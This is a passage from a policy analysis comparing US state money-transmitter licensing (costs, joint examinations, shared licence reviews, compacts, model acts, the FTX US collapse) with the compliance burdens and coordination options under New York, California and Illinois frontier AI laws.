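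**Releasing the weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it in New York, so publishing them is a poor way to avoid the state's law. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the developer could be liable even if it had prohibited use there. However, New York would have difficulty enforcing its law against a foreign laboratory that gave its model away. OKX had American customers and earnings that drew it into an American court, but such a laboratory might have no office, customers or money in the country, so New York could find it in breach and be unable to collect a penalty.

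States have other ways to keep a product out. In *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, an article about Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Scribner (2026) notes that states can already restrict who may use AI, what it may do and where. They can enforce such restrictions more easily against a service with customers in the state than against a file that people have already copied.

### The constitutional limit on reaching beyond a state's borders

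A company that cannot avoid a state's rules may ask a court to strike them down. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long held that this also limits state laws on subjects where Congress has not legislated, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It bars states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states, but few AI bills do that openly. The disputes concern two other principles. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state may not impose a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. States also may not regulate commerce that takes place wholly outside their borders.

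In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made both principles harder to use. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever they were raised. Pork producers, mostly in other states, argued that California was in effect regulating their farms. The Court upheld the law, refusing to strike it down merely because it had large effects elsewhere. According to the lead opinion, farmers could change all their operations, separate the pork meant for California, or stop selling there.

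Companies can still win challenges to state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and four of them sided with the producers, citing an estimated 9.2 percent cost increase and effects on farmers who might never sell in California. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers in other states.

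Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the pork producers' choices. A farmer can keep a separate herd for California, but a developer can't assess a model's risks for New York alone, because the same model runs everywhere. Leaving a state is hard for a developer if others build on its model, and impossible if it has published the weights. Many chatbots are free, so their developers can't raise the price to cover the cost. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that paperwork rules make anyone safer, which would leave little benefit to weigh against the burden.

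Perault and Ramaswamy's case was stronger against the bills of September 2025 than it is against the frontier laws since enacted, because it centres on start-ups and the final laws put most duties on large companies. A single safety framework can also satisfy several states, and a company that reports incidents within New York's deadline will usually meet California's longer one. Their point about open weights still holds, since open-weight developers cannot choose which states their models are used in. But New York can argue that a catastrophe would harm its own residents, and they concede that a judge might accept such a claim without demanding evidence.

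Payments companies could make the same constitutional argument, and theirs is stronger in one respect. Where a state bases reserve requirements on a transmitter's customers nationwide, the strictest state can determine how the company manages money it owes to people elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Digital Asset Companies Struggle Under Patchwork State Licensing* (2026), by three lawyers, calls a challenge to such rules plausible but warns that courts usually defer to state consumer protection laws, especially since the pork case. If a state may set how much money a company holds for customers across the country, it should be able to ask an AI developer to publish a safety plan. But a reserve rule has a more obvious local benefit, because it helps repay the state's own residents if the company fails.

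The first test for AI may come from Colorado. In April 2026 xAI, maker of the Grok chatbot, sued over the state's original AI Act, arguing among other things that it regulated dealings wholly outside Colorado. The law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Payments law has a similar trigger based on residents, but a money transmitter accepts a resident's money itself, while Colorado's law could have reached a developer because of a decision another company made with its software.

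The federal government joined the lawsuit on xAI's side, but its complaint attacked the law as race-conscious. On 27 April, at the parties' joint request, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed in that session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The legislature then replaced the act with a narrower law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), which follows the court's docket to mid-November, records no ruling on any of xAI's claims. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to request the injunction, and it may amend its complaint to challenge the new law.

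## What repeated licensing costs and who pays

A court that weighs a state law's local benefits against its burden on interstate commerce needs some idea of the size of that burden. Payments companies have complained about the cost of state licensing for decades, but they group together several costs that have different causes.

A transmitter that serves only Ohio still needs a compliance officer, an anti-money-laundering programme and audited accounts, which are fixed costs of being a regulated firm. If it expands to Indiana, it must send much the same fingerprints, business plan and financial statements to another regulator, pay another fee and buy another bond. It must also find out how Indiana's law differs from Ohio's and meet any requirements that Ohio doesn't have.

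For a company in n states, the yearly total is:

C(n) = F + r × n + d × (n − 1)

F is the fixed cost, r is the cost of repeating the same filings in each state, and d is the cost of complying with each additional state's different rules. The last term has n − 1 because a company in a single state has only one set of rules to follow. States could lower r by sharing reviews and d by passing identical laws, but F would remain.

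The table applies the formula to two imaginary companies. The amounts are illustrative, although the start-up's r is close to an estimate Lo quotes of about $140,000 a year to maintain licences nationwide, or just under $3,000 a state.

| Illustrative yearly figures | Start-up | Large transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 million | $5 billion |
| Fixed cost (F) | $250,000 | $20 million |
| Repeated filings, per state (r) | $3,000 | $50,000 |
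| Different rules, per extra state (d) | $7,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost in 1 state | $253,000 | $20.05 million |
| Total cost in 49 states | $733,000 | $24.85 million |
| Cost of the other 48 states as a share of revenue | 48% | 0.1% |

The large transmitter pays ten times as much as the start-up to serve the other 48 states, but it has 5,000 times the revenue. Even if every state accepted one filing under one set of rules, the start-up would spend $253,000, a quarter of its revenue.

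Some evidence from banking suggests that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* summarises a study by its chief economist, Tom Siems, who used ten years of survey answers from community banks. The smallest banks spent roughly twice as large a share of their operating expenses on compliance as larger banks. CSBS uses the finding to argue for lighter rules for small banks, but the same reasoning applies to the small transmitters that its members license.

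The formula leaves out the time a company spends waiting for a state's licence, during which it earns nothing from customers there. Xoom, an online remittance company, opened in 2001 and received its last state licence, from Vermont, in September 2013, according to Daly's *States' Rights* (2013), a trade magazine article. Meracord, a payment processor in Tacoma, Washington, waited a year for its California licence.

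The formula also wrongly treats each state's decision as independent. Application forms ask whether any other state has refused the company a licence, so one refusal can damage its applications everywhere else. FaceCash, a California start-up, let customers pay in shops by showing a barcode on their phones. In 2010 California extended its licensing law to transfers within the United States. FaceCash wanted a licence, but said the state would not tell it how much money it needed to qualify. It feared a refusal and soon closed. Its founder, Aaron Greenspan, sued the state. This is the company's account, but in 2013 the legislature did pass a bill to halve the minimum net worth for applicants, from $500,000 to $250,000.

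### What companies say they have paid

The published figures are estimates or companies' own accounts, and they vary widely. Lo quotes an estimate of nearly $180,000 to obtain licences nationwide, plus $140,000 a year to keep them. The estimate excludes lawyers, auditors and designing an anti-money-laundering programme. The average start-up raised just over $1 million in its first funding round in 2014, so licensing could use up about a third of that.

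Bonds are part of the cost of licensing. The five most populous states together required bonds of at least $1.2 million. A company pays an insurer a yearly premium for these bonds, which Lo puts at between 2 and 7 percent of the bond amount. At that minimum, the bonds for those five states alone would cost $24,000 to $84,000 a year.

Meracord told Daly that it had spent just over $10 million and five years on its first 41 licences, or about $244,000 each. Arkady Fridman, an analyst and former PayPal executive, said a single licence could cost up to $500,000 in some states. Meracord's average for one licence is higher than Lo's estimate for the whole country, probably in large part because Lo's estimate leaves out legal fees and staff time. Meracord also had a reason to emphasise the expense, because it sold the use of its licences to payments companies that lacked their own. If its figure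 is typical, the table greatly understates the start-up's costs.

The differences between states' requirements are easier to document than what they cost companies. New York required a bond of at least $500,000 and Florida only $50,000, but Florida also required audited accounts and an anti-money-laundering compliance officer, which New York did not. A company with most of its customers in Florida and a few in New York still had to buy the larger bond, and the work it did for one state's application was of limited use in the other.

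### Whether the cost keeps newcomers out

Knight argues in *Federalism and Federalization on the Fintech Frontier*, a 2017 law review article, that state-by-state licensing protects established companies. Small, young firms have the least money for lawyers and are the most likely to introduce new products. If they stay out of the market, customers pay more and the established companies keep the difference. Knight adds that uniform laws would not end the cost of keeping up with the rules, because any state could later amend its statute or interpret it differently. Banks can offer the same service under more consistent rules.

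Some of the cost comes before a company applies for a licence. In *The Need for a Federal Alternative to State Money Transmission Licensing*, Van Valkenburgh (2018) points out that a company with an unfamiliar product must ask 53 state and territorial regulators whether it needs one. His example is Square, which collects card payments for small merchants as their agent. States disagreed about exempting such agents. Texas reasoned that an agent is legally the same as the merchant, so no one had transmitted any money. Van Valkenburgh, who works for Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, estimates that a careful company could spend "hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars" before opening.

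Neither Knight nor Van Valkenburgh can show how many companies these costs have kept out, so both borrow evidence from other industries. Knight cites Regulation A, a federal rule that lets small companies sell shares to the public with less paperwork. Companies hardly used it while they needed approval from each state, and only one offering qualified in 2011. After a reform let some companies bypass state review, 81 offerings had qualified by October 2016. But the reform also raised the limit on the size of an offering from $5 million to $50 million, which would have attracted companies anyway. Van Valkenburgh notes that the price of a mobile phone call fell by 79 percent between 1993 and 2002, after federal regulators overrode state price rules, but phone networks also improved enormously in those years. He concedes that no data can prove that a single national licence would bring growth.

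Lo's own evidence doesn't fit the argument well. In January 2013 Illinois ordered five companies to stop operating without a licence, and only one of them, a small service for sending money to India, seems to have closed. Square, also among the five, later paid Florida a $507,000 fine and kept operating. PayPal refused to get licences in its early years and gave in only when several states pressured it together. Square and PayPal broke the rules until they could afford to follow them, while FaceCash tried to get permission and closed. The burden of licensing may therefore fall most heavily on start-ups that obey the law.

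Licence records allow only a partial test of the argument. CSBS reported that transmitters held 3,808 licences in 2015 and 5,838 in 2019, a rise of 53 percent. The number of companies barely changed, from 518 to 507, so the average rose from about 7 licences per company to more than 11. The number of companies licensed in 40 or more states rose from 37 to 71.

The trend has continued. The NMLS report for 2019 lists 458 transmitters with 5,734 licences at the end of that year, slightly below CSBS's figures. According to NMLS, 611 companies held 8,589 licences at the end of 2023. The 2024 NMLS report lists 599 companies with 8,858 licences a year later, or almost 15 each.

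Those numbers show that companies can expand nationally under the state system, which rules out the strongest version of the complaint. They don't show that expansion became cheaper, because online companies have customers everywhere and may have had to pay regardless. Some of the increase also has nothing to do with companies' choices. New Mexico and South Carolina introduced licences between 2013 and 2019. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of states managing these licences through NMLS rose from 44 to 49, so some licences counted as new may have already existed on other systems.

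The business is also concentrated. Five companies moved 60 percent of the funds in 2018, according to CSBS. Three of them had licences in every state that required one, another had 49, and the fifth, a cryptocurrency company, had 42. In 2019 the ten largest transmitters handled 79 percent of the $1.3 trillion that customers sent. Licensing costs could cause this concentration, but so could people's tendency to join the app their friends already use. Van Valkenburgh himself describes how a payments company gains from each additional user, so a market with a single national licence might be just as concentrated.

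Nearly half of the companies, 244 of 507, had a licence in only one state. Some were shops that served a local immigrant community and had no wish to expand. Others may have wanted to expand but found the price too high. The count doesn't show how many companies were in each group.

Between May 2014 and May 2018, 173 companies left the licensed business, about 9 percent of the industry each year. CSBS attributes the exits to mergers, changes of business plan, groups that combined several licensed subsidiaries into one, and banks that closed transmitters' accounts for fear of money laundering. PayPal bought Xoom in 2015, two years after the Vermont licence arrived. CSBS does not list licensing costs, but they may have contributed to some of the exits, since a group that merges three licensed subsidiaries into one needs two fewer sets of licences. The larger gap is that the exit figures include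 only companies that once had a licence, so they omit those that gave up before applying, as FaceCash did.

### Forty licences and the collapse of FTX US

In its article on money transmission, CSBS replies to critics that states already run a strong nationwide system, in which they regularly examine companies, coordinate their oversight of national ones and collect quarterly reports on their finances. If many regulators look at the same company, one may notice what the others missed.

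The benefit of repeated review depends on whether regulators investigate independently. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden problem. If 40 regulators investigate independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. If all 40 rely on the same company documents, the chance stays close to 5 percent, and the company has paid for 39 additional reviews that are unlikely to find anything new.

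FTX US is a hard case for this reply. It was the American arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX US listed 40 money transmitter licences on its website and served about a million Americans, according to an opinion article carried by cryptonewz (2022). The Money Services Commissioner of South Carolina's *Consent Order* (2023) records that the state licensed it on 27 January 2022.

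Bloomberg Tax's *Money Transmission Oversight Too Slow for Crypto* (2023) found that state money regulators took no enforcement action against FTX US until the bankruptcy filing. They then acted quickly, but there was little left to prevent. The Georgia Department of Banking and Finance (2022) issued its order after learning that the company's surety bond would be cancelled, and the company's Georgia licence expired on 6 December. Connecticut revoked the company's licence and imposed a penalty, according to the Connecticut Department of Banking's *Order Revoking Money Transmission License*. South Carolina suspended the licence it had granted. In Texas, the commissioner found that FTX US had been moving money without a licence, according to the Texas Department of Banking's *Banking Commissioner Issues Order Relating to West Realm Shires Services Inc* (2022). The company agreed to the Texas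 order without admitting a violation.

The worst trouble was in a part of the FTX group that state licences did not cover. JD Supra's *Called it* recounts a Reuters report that FTX had moved customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading company with the same founder. Forty state examiners could all have missed this if they checked only the American company's accounts.

The same law-firm article suggests that the states' reserve rule might still give American customers a better outcome. That would be a success for state regulation, but one state's rule could have achieved it, since most states' rules cover customers everywhere. Having 39 more states with similar rules adds little except more regulators to enforce them.

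One failure cannot settle the matter, because nobody hears about the companies that the application deterred or an examiner corrected. Two other cases suggest that states can act a little sooner, but usually after a company is visibly in trouble. Several states suspended the licences of BlockFi, a cryptocurrency lender, more than a week before it went bankrupt, but only after it had stopped customers from withdrawing money. Bloomberg Tax argues that a bailout loan from FTX five months earlier should have prompted an investigation.

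JD Supra's *NYDFS Joins Multistate Action Against Money Transmitter for Financial and Licensing Violations* describes the other case, in which an ordinary licensed transmitter disclosed its own worsening finances before the states' interim order of 21 March 2024. The date and circumstances match those of Sigue. The company stopped operating while it still owed customers money and did not have enough unpledged assets to repay them all.

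These cases support Van Valkenburgh's claim that a fiftieth licence adds almost no protection for customers. They do not support abolishing the first licence, because without it no regulator would have had the company's quarterly figures or a bond to call on. Even without issuing a licence, a state can protect its residents from a company already operating there, as Texas showed when it acted against FTX US.

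### The same formula for AI developers

Three states have frontier AI laws, and the main duties in those laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company just above that line might spend a fixed $3 million a year on safety staff, risk assessments and an audit, $100,000 to repeat the filings in each state, and $400,000 to handle each additional state's differences. These numbers are also illustrative. The total for three states is $4.1 million, or 0.8 percent of revenue, compared with 73 percent for the start-up in the payments example.

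If all 50 states passed their own versions of such laws, the total would reach $27.6 million. That would be 5.5 percent of revenue for the smallest covered company, but less than 0.3 percent for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

The differences probably cost AI developers less in practice than in this example, because one safety framework and one incident procedure can largely serve all three states. Payments companies cannot reuse a bond this way, because a bond for New York does not count in Florida. AI developers also don't have to wait for permission, so they avoid the years that Xoom and Meracord spent collecting licences.

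Audits could change this if several states each required their own. A developer that pays only for Illinois's audit can treat it as a fixed cost. But if each state set a different scope and a different list of acceptable auditors, developers would have to repeat the process for each state, as money transmitters do.

Because so few companies would share the cost of New York's new office, each could pay a substantial amount. Washington State, by comparison, had 242 licensed transmitters in May 2026, according to Washington DFI's *Spring 2026 Money Services Industry Update* (2026), and all of them owe the state a yearly assessment.

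The usual argument against a patchwork of state AI laws is that it would burden smaller companies. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025) presented this argument to a House subcommittee in September 2025. Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, said that legislators across the country were considering more than 1,000 AI-related bills, including over 130 in New York. He argued that small firms would struggle to follow them all because states define terms such as "high risk" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. Many of those bills will never become law, and the frontier laws that New York and California did pass place most of their duties on large companies.

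His argument fits laws on the use of AI much better. Colorado's replacement act has no revenue threshold like the one in the frontier laws. It covers software that helps to decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, and a five-person company can sell such software. If that company had $1 million in revenue and customers in 20 states, each with its own version of the law, it might spend $50,000 on fixed costs, $2,000 per state on repeated paperwork and $10,000 to handle the differences in each state's law after the first. The total would be $280,000, or 28 percent of its revenue. No such set of 20 laws exists yet, but laws on the use of AI are where states would most closely repeat what happened in payments.

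A customer of the software, such as a landlord with ten flats in Denver, has to read only Colorado's law, so a uniform national law with the same duties would save the landlord no money. The software company would gain most from uniform rules.

Thierer offers no measured cost for any of these laws. He cites two articles by the policy analyst Will Rinehart that estimate what AI legislation would cost. Both are forecasts, written before California's frontier law was signed. New York's filing duty does not begin until January 2027 and Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, so no developer has yet paid for a full year of compliance with all three frontier laws.

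## Shared examinations and shared licence reviews

States can cut the cost of duplicate work without changing their laws, by accepting one another's findings. If a Texas examiner checked a transmitter's bank balances in March, Ohio gains little by checking them again in April, provided it trusts Texas. State regulators have shared work in this way for more than twenty years, first on examinations and later on licence applications, though every agreement they signed left each state free to do the work again.

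### From nine joint examinations to a national taskforce

The first agreement came from the Money Transmitter Regulators Association (MTRA), whose members are the state agencies that license transmitters. A 2016 paper by CSBS and MTRA dates it to 2002, but CSBS's 2019 report on nonbank supervision dates it to 2009. The earlier date fits better, because a 2005 MTRA newsletter, *State Attorney Generals Agreement to Curb Wire Fraud*, already mentions the signed agreement and nine joint examinations in the previous twelve months. The 2016 paper and the 2019 report both date the detailed protocol for joint examinations to 2010.

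Under MTRA's *Money Transmitter Regulators Cooperative Agreement*, the states that license a company ask one of them to be the "lead state". The lead state schedules the examination, notifies the others of the date, appoints an examiner in charge and shares the findings. Other states can lend examiners. They also promise, as far as their laws allow, not to take action against the lead state over its work. Without that promise, few states would volunteer to lead, because they might have to answer to 40 other regulators if their team missed a fraud.

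Agreeing on a common report was harder. In 2005 MTRA had about 35 member states, and only about 15 of them examined transmitters. MTRA's new president, Joseph Rooney of Maryland, wanted a single core report, but he knew from bank examinations that states often dislike giving up "their way". He proposed adding separate sections for each state's requirements. This made the core report easier to accept, but examiners still had to cover requirements that only one state had.

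In 2012 the two associations drew up a broader agreement for the whole country, the *Nationwide Cooperative Agreement for MSB Supervision* (CSBS, 2012). It created the ten-member taskforce that oversees joint examinations. Each association appoints five members, and no two of the ten can come from the same state. Decisions require six votes. The taskforce could not start work until a majority of states had signed the agreement.

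Under the agreement, states that take part in a joint examination give advance permission for any signatory to get the finished report by asking in writing. The information still belongs to the state that supplied it. The recipient must keep it as confidential as that state's law requires, and must warn that state if a court demands the information.

### One examination, from schedule to penalty

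The examination of Wise US, the American arm of a British money transfer company, shows how the system works in practice.

The taskforce runs a quarterly call for all the states to set the examination schedule. According to CSBS's late-2021 presentation *MSB One Company, One Exam*, the examiner in charge then invites the company's home state to join the examination. States that don't take part agree to try to accept the result instead of visiting the company themselves.

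The company then receives an entry letter and a list of documents to provide. MTRA published its standard versions of both in June 2026, along with its examination manual, which the law firm McDermott summarises in *Beyond the statutory floor* (2026). Examiners check whether the company meets the legal requirements for reserves and net worth, and also look at its wider condition. If it is losing money, they work out how many months it has before it runs out of cash or falls below the legal minimum. They ask for a demonstration of the software that flags suspicious transfers, and compare the number of analysts with the number of alerts. They may ask a cryptocurrency company to move a set amount between its own wallets, then confirm the transfer on the public blockchain.

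At the end of an examination, the examiners meet the company's managers and write a report. Under the accreditation standards that CSBS and MTRA wrote for state agencies, a lead state should deliver these reports within 60 days of the meeting on average. Under the manual, examiners should cite a law for each violation, but they can also list other findings, so they can criticise a company for something that breaks no law.

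The Wise examination ran from 29 January to 15 February 2024 and covered the company's conduct from July 2022 to September 2023, according to the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Consent Order Wise US Inc* (2025). A Wise spokesperson quoted in FinTech Global's *Wise hit with $4.2m penalty for AML failures* (2025) gave the period covered as the dates of the examination itself, which makes a review of less than three weeks sound as if it took fifteen months.

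Nine states took part in examining Wise. American Banker's *Wise fined $4.2 million for multistate compliance lapses* reports that six of them, California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Nebraska, New York and Texas, fined the company for weaknesses in its controls against money laundering. The other three, Colorado, Washington and Wyoming, did not join the enforcement action. The six states shared the findings and the settlement, but California issued its own order under its Money Transmission Act.

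Wise must also have an independent third party confirm that it has fixed the problems, and must send the regulators a written report every quarter for two years, according to PYMNTS's *Wise Settles States' Allegations of Inadequacies in AML/CFT Program*. The states announced the settlement in July 2025, almost 17 months after their shared examination ended.

### How much repetition the states removed

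In 2018 the states conducted 292 examinations of 160 multistate transmitters, or about 1.8 per company examined. Only 85 of the 292 were joint, and CSBS counted 68 examinations that other states accepted. CSBS said the 292 examinations covered 63 percent of "all licensed MSBs" (money services businesses), but that figure leaves out companies licensed in only one state.

If the states had examined each of the 160 companies once, they would have needed 132 fewer examinations, a reduction of 45 percent. CSBS's 2021 presentation also describes 45 percent of examinations in 2018 as "redundant". It therefore seems to count every examination after a company's first in a year as redundant, although some of these may have been useful follow-up visits. On that definition, the number of examinations per company can be calculated from its percentages.

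| Year | Redundant examinations | Examinations per company examined |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 48% | 1.9 |
| 2017 | 43% | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 2019 | 40% | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 32% | 1.5 |
| 2021 (to mid-November) | 7% | 1.1 |

The number of joint examinations rose from 56 in 2016 to 85 in 2018, but the share of examinations that were redundant hardly changed. It rose slightly in 2018, although CSBS said in its 2019 report that repeated examinations had decreased that year. Holding more joint examinations did little to reduce redundancy while other states continued to carry out their own.

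The sharp fall came with One Company, One Exam, a programme that asks states to accept a single examination of each large transmitter. In the pilot, five states examined a national company and twelve others accepted their report. If the company was licensed in at least 40 states, at least 23 of them neither joined the examination nor accepted the report, although some may not have had an examination due.

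The full programme began in 2021 and covered the 78 companies that then operated in 40 or more states, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms*. One state leads each examination, with a team drawn from several others. By 17 November 2021, teams had included four states on average, and states had agreed 235 times to accept a report instead of conducting their own examination.

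The programme probably caused much of the improvement, but the pandemic may have contributed by making it harder for examiners to travel. The 2021 figure also covers less than a full year.

Western Union, which took part in the pilot, praised the programme. Large companies gain the most from it, because a company with licences in 12 states is far below the threshold. Yet repeated examinations cost small companies a far larger share of their revenue. Still, 18 of the 68 joint examinations in 2015 were at companies with licences in 19 or fewer states. The accreditation standards require a state to examine each company, or accept another state's report on it, only once every 60 months, so a small transmitter could go almost five years between examinations.

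When states share a review, they lose the chance that a second, independent one will catch what the first missed, but a joint team can use its specialists better. Jedd Bellman, a former assistant commissioner in Maryland, explains in *RegFi Episode 64*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick, that one state can analyse a company's finances while another examines its computer systems.

Bellman also describes some evidence from mortgage lending that common methods improve examinations. Analysts hired by CSBS to look for patterns in examination results noticed a change in Maryland's data and asked what had happened. Maryland had adopted the multistate examination protocol, and its results had become more consistent. Bellman adds that examiners who all look for the same things may share the same blind spots, and that many still want to do their own examinations.

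### One application, reviewed once

A company that wants to enter several states also faces repeated work when it applies for licences. State regulators built NMLS, a shared licensing system, for the mortgage industry, and Congress wrote it into federal law in 2008. The regulators opened it to money services businesses in 2012. An applicant can submit one set of forms to many states. Its owners and directors give fingerprints once, for an FBI check that all the relevant states can use.

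NMLS also gives regulators information that no single state had. By the end of 2015, 161 transmitters had used it to report more than 174,000 agent relationships, according to CSBS and the Money Transmitter Regulators Association. An examiner can therefore see whether an agent, such as a corner store, works for several companies, which matters if one company has caught the owner stealing.

Even with a shared form, each state still reviews the application and makes its own decision. In September 2017 Washington's regulator proposed that states divide up the review work, and by February 2018 seven states had signed an agreement to do so, according to the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions' *Agreement between seven states launches a new national approach to license MSBs* (2018).

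If a start-up wants licences in ten participating states, the states assign one of them to check its owners' backgrounds, its business plan and its anti-money-laundering procedures. If satisfied, that state issues a certificate, which the start-up has 90 days to use in the other nine. Those states check only their own additional requirements. If the start-up authorises all nine at once, it pays for each person's criminal background check twice instead of ten times.

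Any state can still refuse a licence to a company that holds the certificate, even over something the first state approved, according to the *Multistate MSB Licensing Agreement Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) from the State Regulatory Registry, the CSBS subsidiary that runs NMLS. The Registry adds that a company seeking fewer than five licences may gain little from the programme.

By September 2019, 15 companies had obtained about 150 licences through shared licence reviews, out of 5,838 that transmitters held that year. By January 2024, 12 states could carry out the first review and another 20 accepted it. The other 17 of the 49 states that require a licence, including New York and Florida, did neither.

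Foreign companies and companies that have previously operated without a licence may not be eligible for a shared licence review. Excluding the latter slightly favours start-ups that ask for permission first, as FaceCash did, over those that start operating without it.

The shared review reduces only the cost of repeated filings. A National Law Review article on the 2018 agreement notes that companies still need separate licences and bonds, pay separate fees and follow laws that differ from state to state.

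### Why these agreements were not compacts

The 2018 agreement was a contract between seven state agencies. The same article calls it a "multi-state compact", a common mistake, since a compact would have needed a vote in each state's legislature. The MTRA and CSBS examination agreements were also contracts between agencies.

The difference explains why a state could always examine a company again. A banking commissioner cannot use an agreement to avoid a duty that the legislature has imposed, so if a state's statute requires its own examiners to visit every transmitter, a contract with Texas does not change that. Both examination agreements state that regulators may have no power to waive their own laws. MTRA's agreement lets any state that licenses a company carry out its own examination, bring its own enforcement action and decide applications itself. The 2012 agreement makes each regulator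 "solely responsible" for deciding to rely on another's work, and any member can leave with 90 days' notice.

A true compact could have removed some of these choices. Under the Nurse Licensure Compact, a nurse with a multistate licence from her home state can work in the other member states without applying to each one. A payments compact could have given a transmitter's home-state licence the same effect, or required every member to accept one examination report. Its terms would have been law in each state, so a company could have asked a court to enforce them. A legislature could usually have left the compact by repealing its own statute adopting it, but could not have changed the terms on its own.

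Legislatures had good reasons to hesitate. Under binding reciprocity, customers in Ohio would depend on the work of whichever state licensed the company, even if that state had few examiners. A compact would also have required dozens of legislatures to pass the same text, and possibly the consent of Congress, while agencies only had to sign an agreement with each other.

A compact binds only its members, so it also would not have solved the problem of states that refuse to join. It could have helped states whose own laws stood in the way. In mortgage lending, states continued their own examinations alongside a similar single-examination plan because some would not or legally could not take part, according to Mondaq's *State Bank Regulators Launch Single Exam Plan for Multistate Money Transmitters*.

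### What New York, California and Illinois could share

The three states with frontier AI laws could not currently set up a taskforce like the one for payments, because none of those laws provides for state examiners to inspect developers, but the states could share other things.

Incident reports would be the easiest place to start. A serious incident at a large developer will often trigger a report to all three states, and a shared filing system like NMLS could replace those three reports with one. The states would probably gain more by sharing the follow-up investigation, since all of them could use one engineer's analysis of why a model evaded its controls.

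States sharing AI reports could copy the confidentiality rule in the payments agreements, which requires the recipient to protect a document as the state that supplied it would. But an agreement between agencies cannot override a statute. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", without saying whether another state's agency qualifies. New York's office can pass information to other government bodies. The states may also be more cautious with AI reports, because a leaked account of a weakness in a model's safeguards could help someone exploit it.

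Only Illinois will require an independent audit, so New York and California don't yet have an audit requirement that it could satisfy. New York's attorney general can still read the published report. If New York or California later introduces its own audit, the states could agree on a common core with additional sections for each state, as Rooney proposed for payments. They would do better to agree before each has its own rules and approved auditors, so that they don't have to reconcile methods already in use, as MTRA's members did.

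Redaction could still be an obstacle. Under the payments manual, examiners are to reject redacted board minutes, whereas officials in another state would have to trust an Illinois audit whose full findings they might never see.

Joint examinations of AI developers would need new legislation and examiners who can judge a developer's safety tests. States already struggle to hire specialists for simpler work. Bellman mentions examiners on about $65,000 a year who must assess complex companies worth billions of dollars. AI engineers can earn many times that salary. Bellman's own team of 18, among the larger ones for mortgages, struggled to examine every lender once in five years.

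This scarcity is the best argument for a joint team. Three states that cannot each hire five experts might be able to share five. New York's office has an advantage because the developers it supervises fund it. MTRA's agreement allows states to pay one another for examiners' time, and AI regulators could use a similar clause.

State AI regulators would have to build working relationships before they could share examinations. Payments regulators work mainly in banking or financial departments, and by 2005 they already had an association, a training school and an annual conference that attracted about 240 regulators and company officials. Under the frontier AI laws, reports go to different kinds of agency, and only New York's is a financial regulator.

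The attorneys general enforce all three laws, so they may be the most natural partners, and they have long experience of joint action. In 2005, without a compact or a shared licence, attorneys general from 45 states and the District of Columbia reached a single settlement with Western Union over fraudsters who persuaded people to wire them money. The company agreed to warn customers on its forms, refund transfers that customers stopped in time, and pay $8.1 million for counselling programmes.

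Some states have begun to work together on technology. In April 2025 California's privacy agency and several attorneys general formed a consortium to share expertise and coordinate investigations under their privacy laws. In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, a Democrat and a Republican, started an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft to develop basic safeguards. Neither group can license or examine an AI developer. OpenAI and Microsoft give the task force access to technical knowledge, but the states may need to investigate them, which makes the task force a poor model for supervision.

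Attorneys general usually start cooperating after something has gone wrong. Payments examiners visit companies that no one suspects, so routine reviews like the one at Wise find problems. Joint lawsuits would not give AI regulators this early warning.

A compact could create a joint body with its own examiners, whose findings would count in every member state. But it would be slow to change because all members would normally have to amend the text together, and the thresholds that define a frontier model may soon be out of date. The compact would work better for AI if a joint commission could update those thresholds, but each legislature would then have to give up a decision it has so far made itself.

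## Model acts and copied statutes

Each legislature is free to change the text of a model act, unlike a compact, which binds its members to a single text. Ten states and two territories adopted the first of the two model acts on money transmission in its first two decades. The second spread to most of the country in five years, but many states changed its text.

### A call from Congress and a slow start

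Congress used the *Money Laundering Suppression Act of 1994* to urge states to pass uniform licensing laws, fund their enforcement and develop a model statute, mainly because it wanted to stop money laundering. This was a nonbinding "sense of the Congress," so states faced no penalty for ignoring it. The Act also created the federal registration duty and required the Treasury to report on the states' progress and on possible federal funding for their licensing schemes.

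The Uniform Law Commission, a group of lawyers appointed by state governments to draft laws for all the states, completed the Uniform Money Services Act (UMSA) in 2000. The act covered cheque cashing and currency exchange as well as money transmission, and a licensed transmitter could do all three. Regulators had to investigate each applicant's finances, experience and character, and decide on a complete application within 120 days. If they missed the deadline without extending it for good cause, the applicant automatically got a licence. Such a rule would have helped Meracord, which waited a year for its California licence.

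The *Uniform Money Services Act* put its dollar amounts in square brackets to show that each legislature could substitute its own. The suggested amounts were a $2,000 application fee, a $2,000 licence fee and a bond of $50,000 plus $10,000 for each location, with the additions capped at $250,000. A company with ten locations would need a $150,000 bond under those figures. A state that raised the amount per location to $20,000 would require $250,000 from the same company and could still say that it had adopted the uniform act.

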